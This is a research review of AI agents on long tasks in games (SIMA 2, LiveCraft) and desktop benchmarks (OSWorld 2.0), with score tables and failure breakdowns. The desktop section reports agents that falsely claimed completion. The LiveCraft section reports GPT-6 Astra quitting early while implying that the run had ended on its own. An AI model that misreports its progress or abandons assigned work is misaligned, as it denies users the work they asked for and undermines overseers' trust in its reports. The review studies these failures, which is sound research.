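The deer hunt in Valheim, described earlier, shows why combat is difficult. A small mistake during the approach can scare the deer, and the player then has to catch a running animal instead of hitting a still one. The chase also takes time, and people's combat scores rose substantially without the time limit. SIMA 2's low combat score therefore combines several problems, including slow decisions and imprecise control, and the test can't show how much each contributed.

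### The effect of short tasks

A test that lasts a few seconds can't reveal a failure that takes several minutes to develop. On a 30-second task, an agent that forgets everything that happened more than a minute ago would do just as well as one with a perfect memory. SIMA 2's developers name very long tasks and short memory as limits of their agent, but an agent with both limits could still score highly on these tests.

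Chained tasks last longer, but they leave out much of what makes long tasks difficult. The agent receives each new instruction only after a program has confirmed that the previous part is complete, so it doesn't have to plan the order of the steps, remember the later ones or check whether the last one worked. An agent that had to build a camp from a single request would have to do all three. Chained tasks do test whether an agent can continue correctly from the situation its earlier actions created.

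The team reported scores by game and by skill, but not by task length. They could have tested the effect of length by running chains of two, four and eight similar tasks and comparing the scores with those for single tasks. To test memory and goal verification as well, they could have given the agent the whole list at the start and let it decide when each part was done. The human players worked in roughly this way, because they received all the steps of a chain at once.

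The tests provide better evidence about control and vision, which can cause a failure within seconds, although the scores don't separate the two.

### Acting as a trained skill

Gemini models without gameplay training succeeded on only 3.2% (Flash-Lite) and 7.0% (Pro) of the automatically scored tasks. SIMA 2 did far better, although it started from Flash-Lite, the smaller model. This supports the team's conclusion that acting in a 3D world is a separate skill that developers have to train.

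Later work supports the value of such training. *Player-1* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that succeeded on 9.21% of attempts at 300 Minecraft tasks before training. Learning from examples of gameplay raised this only to 10.54%, but interactive practice then raised it to 38.33%. A larger version improved more with the examples, from 7.79% to 23.38%, and reached 41.04% after practice.

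The claim that general models can't act without special training is harder to defend, because it is based on Gemini models from 2025. By late 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were outscoring the specially trained Script2Play on a different set of Minecraft tasks.

Gameplay training also weakened some of SIMA 2's other skills. The team tested SIMA 2 on programming, competition mathematics and hard science questions after it had learned from recordings and again after reinforcement learning, and compared its results with those of the original Gemini model.

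| Test | Change after learning from recordings | Change after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These changes are relative, so if the original model had scored 60 in mathematics, SIMA 2 would have scored about 51. Reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss in mathematics, but the losses in code and science grew.

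The team considered the losses modest. In other researchers' work, training a model only on actions had destroyed its ability to hold a conversation. The three tests don't show whether the losses affected play, because a model can get worse at hard science questions and still know simple facts that a game requires, such as that a campfire needs wood.

### Games the agent had not played

The team kept two games, ASKA and Minecraft, out of the training and scored the agent in both. ASKA became available only in June 2024, so the team expected it to be new to Gemini as well. People have written about and filmed Minecraft for years, so it could test whether SIMA 2 was able to act on what Gemini already knew about a game.

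SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the first SIMA's in each game. In ASKA, the older agent could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right beside it. SIMA 2 could also navigate unfamiliar menus by reading the button labels.

The Minecraft test used 50 categories of task from MineDojo, a research collection, with 15 starting situations for each. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 categories, including collecting coal and fighting zombies. The first SIMA completed tasks in only two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider.

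The figure of 26 measures the range of the agent's abilities better than its reliability. If one success in 15 attempts was enough for a category to count, an agent with a 5% success rate would have about a 54% chance of passing each category. *Player-1* includes a stricter measure, the number of tasks that a model completed in at least four of eight attempts. Training raised this number from 20 to 136 out of 300. An agent with a 5% success rate would have less than a 0.1% chance of meeting that standard on a given task.

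For comparison with SIMA 2, the team recruited people who had played other video games but not Minecraft or ASKA. The players received written instructions on the controls and basic rules. After two or three tasks they had learned too much to count as beginners, so the team used only their first attempts. These first-time players succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of the time on 25 ASKA tasks. The team suggested that SIMA 2's performance in an unfamiliar game was approaching that of a person playing it for the first time.

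The developers also warned against reading too much into the comparison. People more often failed because they ran out of time, while agents failed because they explored badly. A person who is slowly learning the controls would probably succeed with a few more minutes, but extra time would be less useful to an agent that keeps searching the wrong area. People also learned faster. By the fourth task, a player may know the menus and the layout of the world, whereas SIMA 2 has a short memory and would need further training to keep what it had learned.

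In a separate demonstration, a person guided SIMA 2 through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game in which the player cleans black and red slime off a polluted planet with a handheld suction tool. None of the training games had this tool. SIMA 2 inferred from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it should hold down the left mouse button. It also climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared two areas. The team did not try to go further. The demonstration shows that the agent could use a new tool when the game displayed instructions for it, but one guided run does not provide a success rate.

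### Familiar skills and unfamiliar controls

Not everything in a new game is new to an agent. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between recognising things that look different, using controls that work differently and reasoning about different rules. An agent may succeed in a held-out game without learning any new rules, because it already knows how to walk to objects and pick them up.

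SIMA 2 may also have learned about Minecraft elsewhere. The survey describes a test in which researchers renamed every term in the card game Slay the Spire and found that models had relied partly on what they already knew about the game. SIMA 2's developers expected such knowledge to help in Minecraft, so success there is weaker evidence of how the agent would do in a game that no one has written about.

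Matthew Guzdial, a researcher at the University of Alberta, was not surprised that SIMA 2 did well in many games, because most of them use similar keyboard and mouse controls, Coinlive reports. He doubted that the agent would do well in a game with "weird input".

The held-out tests don't resolve this objection, because in ASKA, Minecraft and The Gunk the player walks with the keyboard and looks around with the mouse, as in many of the training games. Space Engineers has less common controls, since the player can fly in any direction with a jetpack, but SIMA 2 had trained on it. The first-time human players also had experience with other games, so their scores don't show how people would cope with strange controls either.

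One study described by Luo and colleagues gives the objection some support. The researchers trained 120 versions of a game-playing model on different amounts and varieties of data. Early in training, the models improved across many worlds as they learned the shared controls. Later, they improved only in the training worlds and similar ones. Skill with the shared controls therefore transferred more widely than knowledge of a particular world.

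The survey proposes changing one part of a game at a time. To test Guzdial's objection, a developer could keep the same scene and task but make the W key move the character backwards. An agent that watches the results of its actions should notice that its target tree is getting smaller on the screen and try another key. If it keeps pressing W, it is relying on what it learned in earlier games. A second test could keep the controls and change the rules, for example by making wood useless for building.

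### Photorealistic worlds

The team also placed SIMA 2 in worlds created by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that turns a description or a picture into a scene that responds to a keyboard and mouse. The scenes looked like real streets and countryside, whereas SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research worlds. None could have been in SIMA 2's training data, because Genie 3 had just created them.

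SIMA 2 could walk to particular places and objects in many of these scenes, which suggests that its vision wasn't limited to the art styles of its training games. Most of the tasks involved finding and approaching something, so they required less precise control than hunting a deer or building a shelter.

The developers see SIMA 2 as a step towards robots. Guzdial questioned whether visual skills learned in games would transfer to robots, because images from a robot's camera are much messier. Frederic Besse, an engineer at Google DeepMind, told TechCrunch that SIMA 2 has more to do with understanding what needs to be done than with controlling physical joints and wheels.

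### Learning from its own attempts

SIMA 2's developers tested whether it could improve in the game ASKA without human examples. They used one Gemini model to suggest tasks that seemed possible from the current situation, and another to score a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. A score of at least 50 counted as a success. The scoring instructions rewarded completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions, and the developers had adjusted them to match human preferences on a small set of videos. The agent trained on its scored attempts and then tried again.

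In the first trial, the team gave SIMA 2 a fixed list of tasks, such as picking up sticks or opening a workshop's menu. It initially succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on average on every task, and its overall average was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

This result is limited because the agent's training and final test used the same tasks, and the same Gemini model scored both. If that model tended to overrate a certain kind of attempt, training would encourage the agent to make more such attempts, and its score would rise without a matching improvement in play. Ratings from people who had no part in the training would have been a stronger check.

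In a trial in Genie 3's worlds, SIMA 2 practised tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then tried new tasks in natural scenes. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the new ones. The agent had therefore learned something more general than how to complete the practice tasks, although Gemini still did the scoring.

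In another trial in ASKA, the team let Gemini choose the practice tasks as well. When the agent's scores showed a weakness, such as in using the game's unusual crafting menu, Gemini could assign more practice on it. To test the trained agent, a person started a new game and told it what to do at each stage. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The shelter is a result in the game, so this evidence depends less on Gemini's judgement. But the person chose the order of the steps, and the agent only had to carry out one instruction at a time.

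## Experiments that change the clock, the view and the controls

Researchers can repeat a task and change one condition at a time to find out whether an agent acted too late, misread the screen or pressed the wrong keys. Xie and colleagues did this for long tasks in a 3D world with LiveCraft, their set of Minecraft tests. They varied whether the world kept running while a model computed, what view of the world the agent received, and how it acted.

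### The tasks and the scoring

The final goal of Minecraft's survival mode is to defeat the Ender Dragon. A player has to gather wood, make stone and then iron tools, mine diamonds, and collect rare materials in a dangerous dimension called the Nether. The player uses those materials to make Eyes of Ender, which are thrown to find an underground stronghold containing a portal to the dragon.

Xie and colleagues split this sequence into eight stages, each limited to two hours. Every stage starts from a prepared world that supplies the necessary equipment, so an agent that can't make iron tools can still search for the stronghold. In a separate ten-hour game, the agent starts with nothing and has to go through the whole sequence. The other 20 tasks use maps built by Minecraft players, two from each of ten categories, including mazes, puzzles, fights and parkour (courses of difficult jumps).

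LiveCraft's hidden checking program records each checkpoint the agent reaches, such as crafting a tool or entering the Nether. A stage has 7 to 15 checkpoints, and its score is the percentage reached. Each map is worth 100 points. A death doesn't lower the score, but it sends the character back to its starting point. The run ends after 50 deaths, or 200 in the ten-hour game.

The team tested four general models, all at medium reasoning effort with a 200,000-token context window. GPT-6 Astra ran in the Codex harness and the other three in Claude Code. The team did not test an agent trained on gameplay, so the results may not apply to much faster agents like Lumine 2.

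### Scores in a running world

In the main setting, the agent sees only screenshots, acts only by keyboard and mouse, and plays in a world that never waits. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Model | Eight stages | 20 maps | Ten-hour game | All 29 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3 | 10.8 | 32.9 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.7 | 5.9 | 15.8 | 12.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 12.8 | 7.4 | 17.1 | 9.2 |
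| GPT-6 Astra | 11.5 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 7.3 |

No model solved any of the 29 tasks, where solving a task meant passing every checkpoint. More than two-thirds of these tasks are maps, so the overall score depends mostly on maps. Xie and colleagues ran the models on 50 more maps, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved three.

The models earned most of their stage points early in the game. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored 76.9 on the stage for stone tools and food. No model scored above 20 on iron tools, diamonds or the Nether, and all scored zero on opening the final portal and fighting the dragon. No model reached the stronghold, but three scored 50 on the search for it by making and throwing Eyes of Ender, which they could do without travelling.

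### Stopping the clock

In the running world, a model call took 14 to 45 seconds on average, depending on the model. The character stood still during the call, and monsters could attack it. In the paused version, the world moved only while the agent carried out an action.

Pausing lowered the death rate across all the stage runs from 10.5 to 5.7 per hour of game time. The typical benefit was probably smaller, because three runs by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each of which hit the limit of 50 deaths, account for 150 of the 385 deaths in the running world. Without those three runs, the running-world rate would have been between 6.4 and 9.1. With pausing, the rate hardly changed for GPT-6 Astra and rose from 5.4 to 11.4 for GLM-5.3-Flash, although the higher figure is based on only about five deaths.

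No model solved a stage, even with the world paused. Pausing raised the four models' average stage score only from 20.6 to 24.2, and running the world at half or quarter speed raised it to about 24.5.

Xie and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. Each model's average covers eight stages, so a single run can shift it by as much as 12.5 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's stage average fell from 27.7 to 21.0 when the world paused, entirely because its score on one stage dropped from 76.9 to 23.1. A second attempt at that stage might have reversed the fall.

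The two-hour limit also kept counting down while the game was paused, and 22 of the 32 paused runs used it up. GLM-5.3-Flash averaged only three minutes of game time per run. Some paused agents might have got further with a longer limit. But they had enough chances to act, because every model made at least as many decisions per stage in the paused world as in the running one.

Pausing matters much more in short, fast tasks. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tests models on 100 small games that require quick reactions, all written by coding agents. In one, the player enters a code by clicking keys on a keyboard that keeps rotating in 3D. Models saw only screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed. Its pass rate rose to 17% when the games ran 4 times slower, 48% at 16 times slower and 57% at 64 times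 slower. When the games paused, it passed 75%.

When a game runs 64 times slower, a 13-second response takes only about 0.2 seconds of game time, roughly a person's reaction time. GPT-6 Astra still scored 18 points below its paused result at that speed, so some games stayed difficult as long as anything kept moving. The games were hard for people too, as one of the researchers, seeing each game for the first time, solved 9 of 20 at normal speed.

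Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting increased its pass rate from 58% to 75% when the games were paused while it reasoned, but only from 8% to 9% at normal speed. LiveCraft ran its models at medium effort, so they might have done better in the paused world at a higher setting.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six games, including Tetris and a version of Mario. The models received text descriptions of the games, so vision can't explain the results. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response, while Jev, a model that only picks from a list of possible actions, took about half a second. With the games paused, GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than Jev in five of the six. With the games running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

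Speed alone wasn't enough either, since none of the 13 models Pan and colleagues tested averaged more than 16.62 in the running games. The team then had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections in paused copies of the games and write instructions for Jev. This raised Jev's average to 24.19 without slowing its play.

Extra planning during play can do more harm than good. In the shooting game ROAR, Wang and colleagues tested methods that add reasoning, such as putting one model in charge of a whole team, and found that the added delay could cancel the benefit. Time pressure also reduced stronger models' lead when agents competed, because it hurt their play too.

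Many game benchmarks pause the game while the model thinks, so that they can compare models fairly. *GameWorld* (2026) explains that in a running game, a slower model faces a harder situation by the time it acts, so its score reflects both thinking time and playing ability. A score from a paused game measures the quality of a model's decisions but can greatly overstate how well the model would play if the game kept running.

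### Giving the agent text

To study perception, Xie and colleagues kept the world paused and the keyboard and mouse the same, and changed only what the agent received. In one version, each screenshot came with text listing the character's position, direction, health, hunger, inventory and the block it was aiming at.

The readout raised the average stage score of every model. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 17.4 points, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 9.7, GPT-6 Astra 6.9 and GLM-5.3-Flash 2.3. It also helped all four models in the running world, so the gains are less likely to be due to luck. However, the readout also includes information that the screen did not show, such as exact coordinates and the contents of a closed inventory. Some of the gain may come from this extra information rather than from information that the models had misread on the screen.

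Another version replaced the screenshots with text. The agent could ask which blocks and creatures were in view and what was at a given location, so it no longer had to judge distance from a flat picture. Three models did better this way than with screenshots and the readout together. But Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.6, almost the same as with screenshots alone and well below the 55.8 it reached with screenshots and the readout. The pictures seem to give it information that a list of blocks leaves out, perhaps the layout of the terrain.

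The tools that supply this text also give agents a map of the places they have seen and a way to save notes. The text versions may therefore have improved the agents' memory as well as their perception.

### Replacing keys with commands

Xie and colleagues also replaced the keyboard and mouse with commands for simple actions, such as walking to a nearby point, mining a block within reach or crafting an item from a recipe. The agent still chooses every action, but it no longer has to steer the camera or time key presses.

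These are the average stage scores for each combination of view and controls, all with the world paused:

| View | Controls | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Keyboard and mouse | 38.4 | 21.0 | 21.4 | 15.8 |
| Screenshots and text readout | Keyboard and mouse | 55.8 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 22.7 |
| Text only | Keyboard and mouse | 38.6 | 42.2 | 45.1 | 27.7 |
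| Screenshots | Commands | 32.6 | 29.8 | 24.4 | 16.0 |
| Text only | Commands | 81.0 | 70.5 | 45.2 | 75.7 |

With screenshots, commands made little difference. Three models gained between 0.2 and 8.8 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 lost 5.8. With text, the same commands added 28.3 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 42.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 48.0 for GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.1 for GLM-5.3-Flash. A single lucky run could add at most 12.5 points, so it can't explain the three large gains.

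The difference probably arises because even a reliable command needs the right target. Suppose an agent wants to mine coal that is partly hidden by leaves. With screenshots, it has to name a point in the picture, and the software mines the first block behind that point. If the point is on a leaf, the command removes the leaf. With text, the agent can name the coal's location directly.

Most of this effect appears only when both conditions change together. For GPT-6 Astra, switching from screenshots to text added 11.9 points and switching from keys to commands added 0.2, but making both changes added 59.9. A developer who tested only the commands might have concluded that control was not a problem.

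The screenshot version of the commands replaced the game's normal display of health and items with a simpler strip and showed the inventory as separate images. These differences may have lowered its scores and made the gap with the text version look somewhat larger.

Pausing also helped agents much more when they had text and commands than when they had screenshots. With text and commands, the average stage score rose from 40.7 in the running world to 68.1 in the paused one, and the number of solved stages from 4 to 14 out of 32. The small effect of pausing with screenshots therefore suggests that agents that couldn't see and act reliably had little use for the extra time, not that time pressure is unimportant.

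On the 14 community maps that allow slow decisions, such as mazes and puzzles, text and commands raised the average score in the running world from 9.6 to 28.0, and pausing the world did not raise it further. Time pressure remained a problem on the six maps with timed jumps, falls or fights. No combination of view and controls averaged above 5 points there in the running world, and text and commands in a paused world averaged only 11.2.

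Chen and colleagues seem to blame control more. They traced most first errors in GTAGym, their tests based on Grand Theft Auto V, to badly chosen inputs or a failure to adjust as the situation changed. But they classified errors by watching what the agents did, and an agent that turns too far may have misjudged where the target was. Replacing the view, as Xie and colleagues did, can separate poor control from misperception. The games also require different skills, since landing a plane takes more continuous adjustment than mining a block.

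Unfamiliar rules also cause failures. Aggarwal and Welleck gave a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, a written explanation of game controls and rules that players normally have to work out by experimenting. Its pass rate rose from 11.3% to 16.2%. In a different test with the games paused, simpler controls raised its pass rate from 29.8% to 33.2%.

### High-level routines

Xie and colleagues also gave the models routines that automate large parts of survival play. A single call can find, reach and mine several blocks of a given kind, make an item and everything it requires, or shoot the dragon. The routines also read game data hidden from ordinary players, including the location of ores buried in rock. When the world keeps running while the model thinks, some routines make the character eat and avoid danger in the meantime.

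With these routines, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.9 on the stages in the running world, compared with 51.2 with text and commands and 30.3 with the screen. The routines helped it less on the community maps, since code for collecting iron is of little use in a maze or a jumping course. Its average there was 10.8 with the screen, 28.4 with text and commands, and 39.6 with the routines. The other three models gained less than four points on the maps from adding the routines.

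Claude Opus 5.5 was also the only agent to defeat the dragon in LiveCraft's ten-hour game, using routines in a paused world. It missed three other checkpoints, which lowered its score to 96.1. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes agents that defeated the dragon by writing their own programs.

Models can also write such programs for fast games, as they did with AutoPILOT. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra run code, its pass rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. For the rotating keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key in the picture and clicked it within 200 milliseconds.

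### Progress that stalls

Agents using the screen in the running world made most of their progress early. They averaged 20.6 points on the stages, earning 13.1 in the first quarter of the run and 3.5 in the second half. In 13 of the 32 runs, they reached no checkpoint. Agents with text and commands earned 12.6 points in the second half of their runs, and agents with the high-level routines earned about 40.

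Xie and colleagues see this as a sign of poor long-term visual memory. An agent with only screenshots has to remember where it has been, while the text tools keep a map and notes. This explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test memory separately. Removing only the map and notes would have shown how much they contributed. The later checkpoints may also be harder to reach with a screen, keyboard and mouse.

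Information lost in compaction can't explain all of the stalls. GPT-6 Astra never filled its context window in a stage played through the screen, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in only a few runs. When these models failed to use something they had seen earlier, the harness had usually not replaced it with a summary.

GTAGym offers some evidence that a longer record helps. Chen and colleagues compared a simple harness that kept at most ten recent screenshots with Codex, which keeps a longer history and summarises it when necessary. All six models scored higher overall with Codex, by 0.9 to 10.0 points. In one chase, GPT-6 Astra remembered that an approach had been blocked and tried a different one. Codex also received its instructions in the first screenshot instead of as text, so the history was not the only difference.

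Summaries also caused new errors. Kimi-K3 correctly identified that it had to reach a rooftop, but after compaction it began following a driving goal instead, and a later summary left out the rooftop. GLM-5.3-Flash confused two map markers and based later decisions on that mistake.

### How the runs failed

Xie and colleagues had an AI agent choose one main cause for each failed run from a fixed list. The labels cover the stages and maps, with the running and paused worlds combined:

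| Result | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Text and commands |
|---|---|---|
| Got lost | 65 | 35 |
| Stopped early | 55 | 43 |
| Died | 50 | 64 |
| Poor control | 29 | 18 |
| Lacked knowledge | 17 | 14 |
| Too slow | 3 | 16 |
| Technical or other problem | 5 | 5 |
| Solved | 0 | 29 |
| **Total runs** | **224** | **224** |

The labels are only a rough guide to causes. The labelling agent worked from a summary of each run, selected excerpts and the player's final message, and it could give each run only one label. If a zombie kills a character while the model takes 30 seconds to respond, the agent could choose "died", which describes the result, or "too slow", which describes the cause. It labelled only three of the screen runs "too slow", although the clock experiments show that slow decisions hurt performance in fast tasks.

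Individual runs help explain the labels. In a maze, GLM-5.3-Flash came within three blocks of the exit button but never pressed it. On a map where the player must survive waves of monsters, it went looking for food and died, apparently without understanding the aim. On one jumping course, all four models scored zero in the running world.

Two other runs by GLM-5.3-Flash show how one setback can ruin a long task when the agent can't recover from it. In the iron-tools stage, its character died underground and lost its equipment. The agent spent the rest of the run searching for the place where it had died. The world was paused while the agent thought, so time pressure doesn't explain the failure.

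In the other run, the agent searched for the stronghold in the running world. It worked out which direction to go but then became disoriented in a forest at night. It died 11 times and never came within 800 blocks of its destination. Each death sent the character back to its starting point, so the agent had to cross the same terrain again.

### Stopping early

GPT-6 Astra often stopped playing with most of its time left. It ended 108 of its 168 stage and map runs itself, typically after 15 minutes, and scored zero in 63 of them. In the screen versions of the stages, it ended every run itself, after 5 to 56 of the 120 minutes. It accounted for 42 of the 68 screen runs that models ended themselves.

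The model's final messages correctly reported that it had not finished, so this wasn't a failure of goal verification. Some of the messages read as if something other than the model had ended the run. In one, the model said that it had mined iron but could not finish "before the run ended", although it had 78 minutes left. After two deaths on another map, it wrote that it had "stopped rather than risk the remaining three lives".

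Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 Astra scored low because it stopped early. In the ten-hour game with text and commands, it quit the version where the world keeps running after 31 minutes, with 7.9 points. It played the paused version to the end and scored 43.4, within the range of the other models.

The results with the screen fit this explanation less well. GPT-6 Astra played the full ten hours in the paused world with screenshots but averaged 15.8, the lowest score of the four models. In the paused stages with text and commands, it averaged 75.7, though it made about 75 decisions per run with either set of controls. One command can accomplish more than a few key presses, but the gap suggests that the model also had trouble seeing or acting through the screen.

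GPT-6 Astra's stopping also affects the other comparisons. It had the fewest deaths of the four models in the running stages, 2.9 per run, partly because it played for the shortest time. When the world ran at half speed, it played longer and died 11.5 times per run.

Agents also stop early in other kinds of work. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that agents themselves ended 65.6% of their runs on the AutoLab benchmark, at a median of 32% of the available time. They tended to stop just after handing in work, whether or not they had recently been improving. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), where coding agents write programs that play games, Astra solved the task quickly, confirmed the result and stopped, but in LiveCraft it stopped without a solution.

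Whether a model stops early also depends on the task. On the engineering problems in *OWE-Bench* (2026), the two GPT models worked until the time limit, while the two Claude models stopped on their own. *OWE-Bench* also gave Claude Opus 5.5 different deadlines for the same task, and the model identified the deadline early and paced its work to fit. In a similar LiveCraft test, the harness could send GPT-6 Astra a message whenever it tries to stop, with the time remaining and a request to continue. Any extra points would show how much of its low score came from stopping early.

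## Long tasks on desktop software

Desktop software lacks many of the difficulties of a 3D game. The interface is two-dimensional, buttons mostly stay in place, and a spreadsheet doesn't change while the model computes. An agent's failures are therefore more likely than in a game to come from forgetting a requirement or skipping a check, rather than misjudging a distance or reacting too late.

### From OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0

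XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* benchmark, released in 2024, contains 369 tasks, including eight that need manual setup and that researchers may leave out. The agent works on a real Ubuntu desktop with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP, and a program then checks the state in which the agent left the desktop and files. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* reports that the best model at release completed 12.2% of the tasks, while people completed 72.4%. By July 2026, the top entry on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, had reached 90.2%.

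In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best agents scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and key presses. Several models lost no points because of their actions in the browser. Most of the remaining losses came from misreading values on the screen.

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) argues that high scores on the original benchmark overstate what agents can do. A typical task in the first OSWorld takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps, and rarely involves more than one or two applications. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task when it made one call at a time.

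The tasks imitate professional and personal work, such as filing an expense claim or applying for a visa. They use 31 websites built for the purpose, including copies of an email service and a bank, so that every run starts from the same records. In some tasks, new messages arrive partway through and change the requirements. In others, the agent has to notice that something is missing and ask a simulated user about it.

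Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The scoring program checks only the final state, so the agent can work in any order. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, while full completion requires all of them. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would fully complete only about 25% of its tasks.

These were the results at release, with a limit of 500 steps. The first three models could send several inputs in one step, and the other two sent one at a time.

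| Model | Fully completed | Partial score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | 224,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | 150,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | 37,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22.30 | 185,900 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | 70,800 |

Including the cost of failed attempts, each completed task cost about $350 with Claude Opus 4.8 and about $200 with GPT-5.5. These figures are the cost per attempt divided by the completion rate.

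Success fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but it and the three other models in this comparison completed none of the 17 longest, which take more than about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Short tasks could be difficult too. Among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, meaning the models' average partial score was above 0.7. Some of these short tasks involve a moving pop-up or require the agent to check an edited video by eye. Yuan and colleagues conclude that time horizons measured on software engineering carry over only partly to desktop work.

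Scores have risen since June. AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% full completion on September 1, about twice the best score when the benchmark was released. But later tests were not all run under the same conditions, and Steel.dev warns that its list mixes runs by the benchmark's developers with runs by vendors.

### How the runs failed

Yuan and colleagues labelled the problems in every run by four of the models. A run could have several labels. These are the numbers of runs, out of 108 per model, for the two strongest of the four:

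| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Final result not exactly as required | 92 | 91 |
| Stopped too early or wrongly reported completion | 90 | 86 |
| Repeated attempts without progress | 61 | 98 |
| Lost track of the goal or its requirements | 52 | 58 |
| Misread the screen or missed a target | 22 | 50 |
| Ran out of steps or time | 1 | 26 |

False claims of completion are a central problem here, though the desktop label for them also covers agents that stopped without checking the result well enough. GPT-5.5 completed only 14 tasks but ran out of steps or time just once, so it ended almost all of its failed runs itself. In LiveCraft, GPT-6 Astra also stopped early, but it correctly reported in its final messages that it had not finished. Artificial Analysis found the same problem in its much easier office tasks, where agents that lost points usually still reported the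 work as done.

Recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of each model's activity. This suggests a low repair rate in the recovery model from the theory of long tasks, although an agent that makes few mistakes would also spend little time fixing them.

According to Yuan and colleagues, the failures were not mainly about basic control of the interface, but by their own labels Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reading or hitting something on the screen in almost half of its runs. GPT-5.5 had this trouble less often, which doesn't necessarily mean that it clicks more accurately. It worked mostly through code and made meaningful use of the visible interface in only 29 runs, compared with 87 for Claude Opus 4.7.

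*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) also found misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current goal. It divided more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and scored the agents' progress through them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld.

The labels in the table have two weaknesses. GPT-5.5 assigned them, including those for its own runs, although people then checked the results. The labels also mark about 40% of both models' runs as possibly affected by a mismatch between the state the agent reached and the state the scoring program recorded, so the benchmark may have caused some failures.

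### An expense claim in 493 steps

One OSWorld 2.0 task shows how an agent can do most of the work correctly and still fail. The user asks the agent to claim back the costs of attending a conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The receipts are in an email inbox, the charges are in a bank account, and a policy document on the screen explains the rules. The user adds that an earlier claim contains their personal details.

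The agent began with the policy. By step 9, it had reached the account codes for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare, and the rules for attachments. It then turned to the inbox. At step 102, it opened a receipt for four nights' accommodation, which listed a nightly rate of $461.50, a service fee of $260.61, taxes of $247.38 and a total of $2,353.99. At step 139, it found the employee number and cost centre in the earlier claim. By step 249, it was comparing the receipts with the bank's records.

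At step 274, the agent wrote a short program that put pictures of the evidence into three documents. It began filling in the new claim at step 290, about 280 steps after reading the policy. At step 492, it submitted a form with five expenses and three attachments.

The claim scored 0.76. Some of the location details for the daily allowance were wrong, and several images were missing from the attachments. Yuan and colleagues attribute such errors to agents keeping early information only in their compressed reasoning. The agent could have reopened the policy and compared it with the form before submitting, but by then it had used almost all of its 500 steps.

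In another task, the requirements changed while the agents were working. An accountant's manager posts rules for purchase orders in a team chat, then makes an exception for a camera, and later raises the hardware budget from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved vendor. An agent that read the chat only once would fill in the form by the old rules. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed one late approval. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a row it should have left alone.

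### StructAgent: a record the agent can check

A better record of progress might reduce both forgotten details and false claims of completion. StructAgent, the harness by Wu and colleagues, replaces the agent's long history with a record of what the current subgoal requires, useful values such as file paths, and the evidence collected so far. Each requirement is marked as pending, verified or invalidated.

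A planner reads the record and chooses a subgoal, an actor attempts it, and a verifier looks for evidence of the result. Only the verifier can change a requirement's status. Besides the screenshot, it can check a saved file, a spreadsheet cell or the browser's current address. If it later finds that an edit has undone earlier work, it can mark the requirement as no longer met.

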